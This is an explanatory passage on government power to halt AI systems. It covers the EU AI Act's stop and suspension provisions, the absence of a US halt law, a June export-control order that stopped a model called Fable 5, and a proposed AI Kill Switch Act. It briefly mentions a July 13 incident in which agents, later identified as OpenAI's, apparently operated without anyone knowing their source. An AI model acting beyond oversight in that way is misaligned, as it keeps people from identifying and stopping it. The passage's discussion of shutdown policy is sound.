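Only seven of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed contain binding requirements on stopping. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a stop button for the people overseeing a high-risk system, and Article 26 requires an organization using such a system to suspend it if the organization has reason to consider the system a risk. Perez reads the Act as not specifying who else may order a suspension, on what evidence, or when the system may run again. No US law written for AI lets officials halt a running system,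 so the June directive had to rely on export controls. A presidential order on AI from the week before gave no such power. Members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, but on November 12 Feldgoise and colleagues at CSET still described such measures as proposals, some of which would let officials order a shutdown. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

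One argument against such powers is the June order, which was unpublished, relied on a finding that the developer disputed, and took a model away from a vast number of users. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard would essentially halt all new releases by leading developers. Officials could also use the power to punish a company they disliked. And they could use it only if they knew which company to order. On July 13, no official could have told OpenAI to stop its agents, because nobody knew that the agents were OpenAI's. These are strong reasons to limit the power and to require published evidence and a quick appeal, but weaker reasons to have no law, since the government stopped Fable 5 without one. Anthropic objected to the order but said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.
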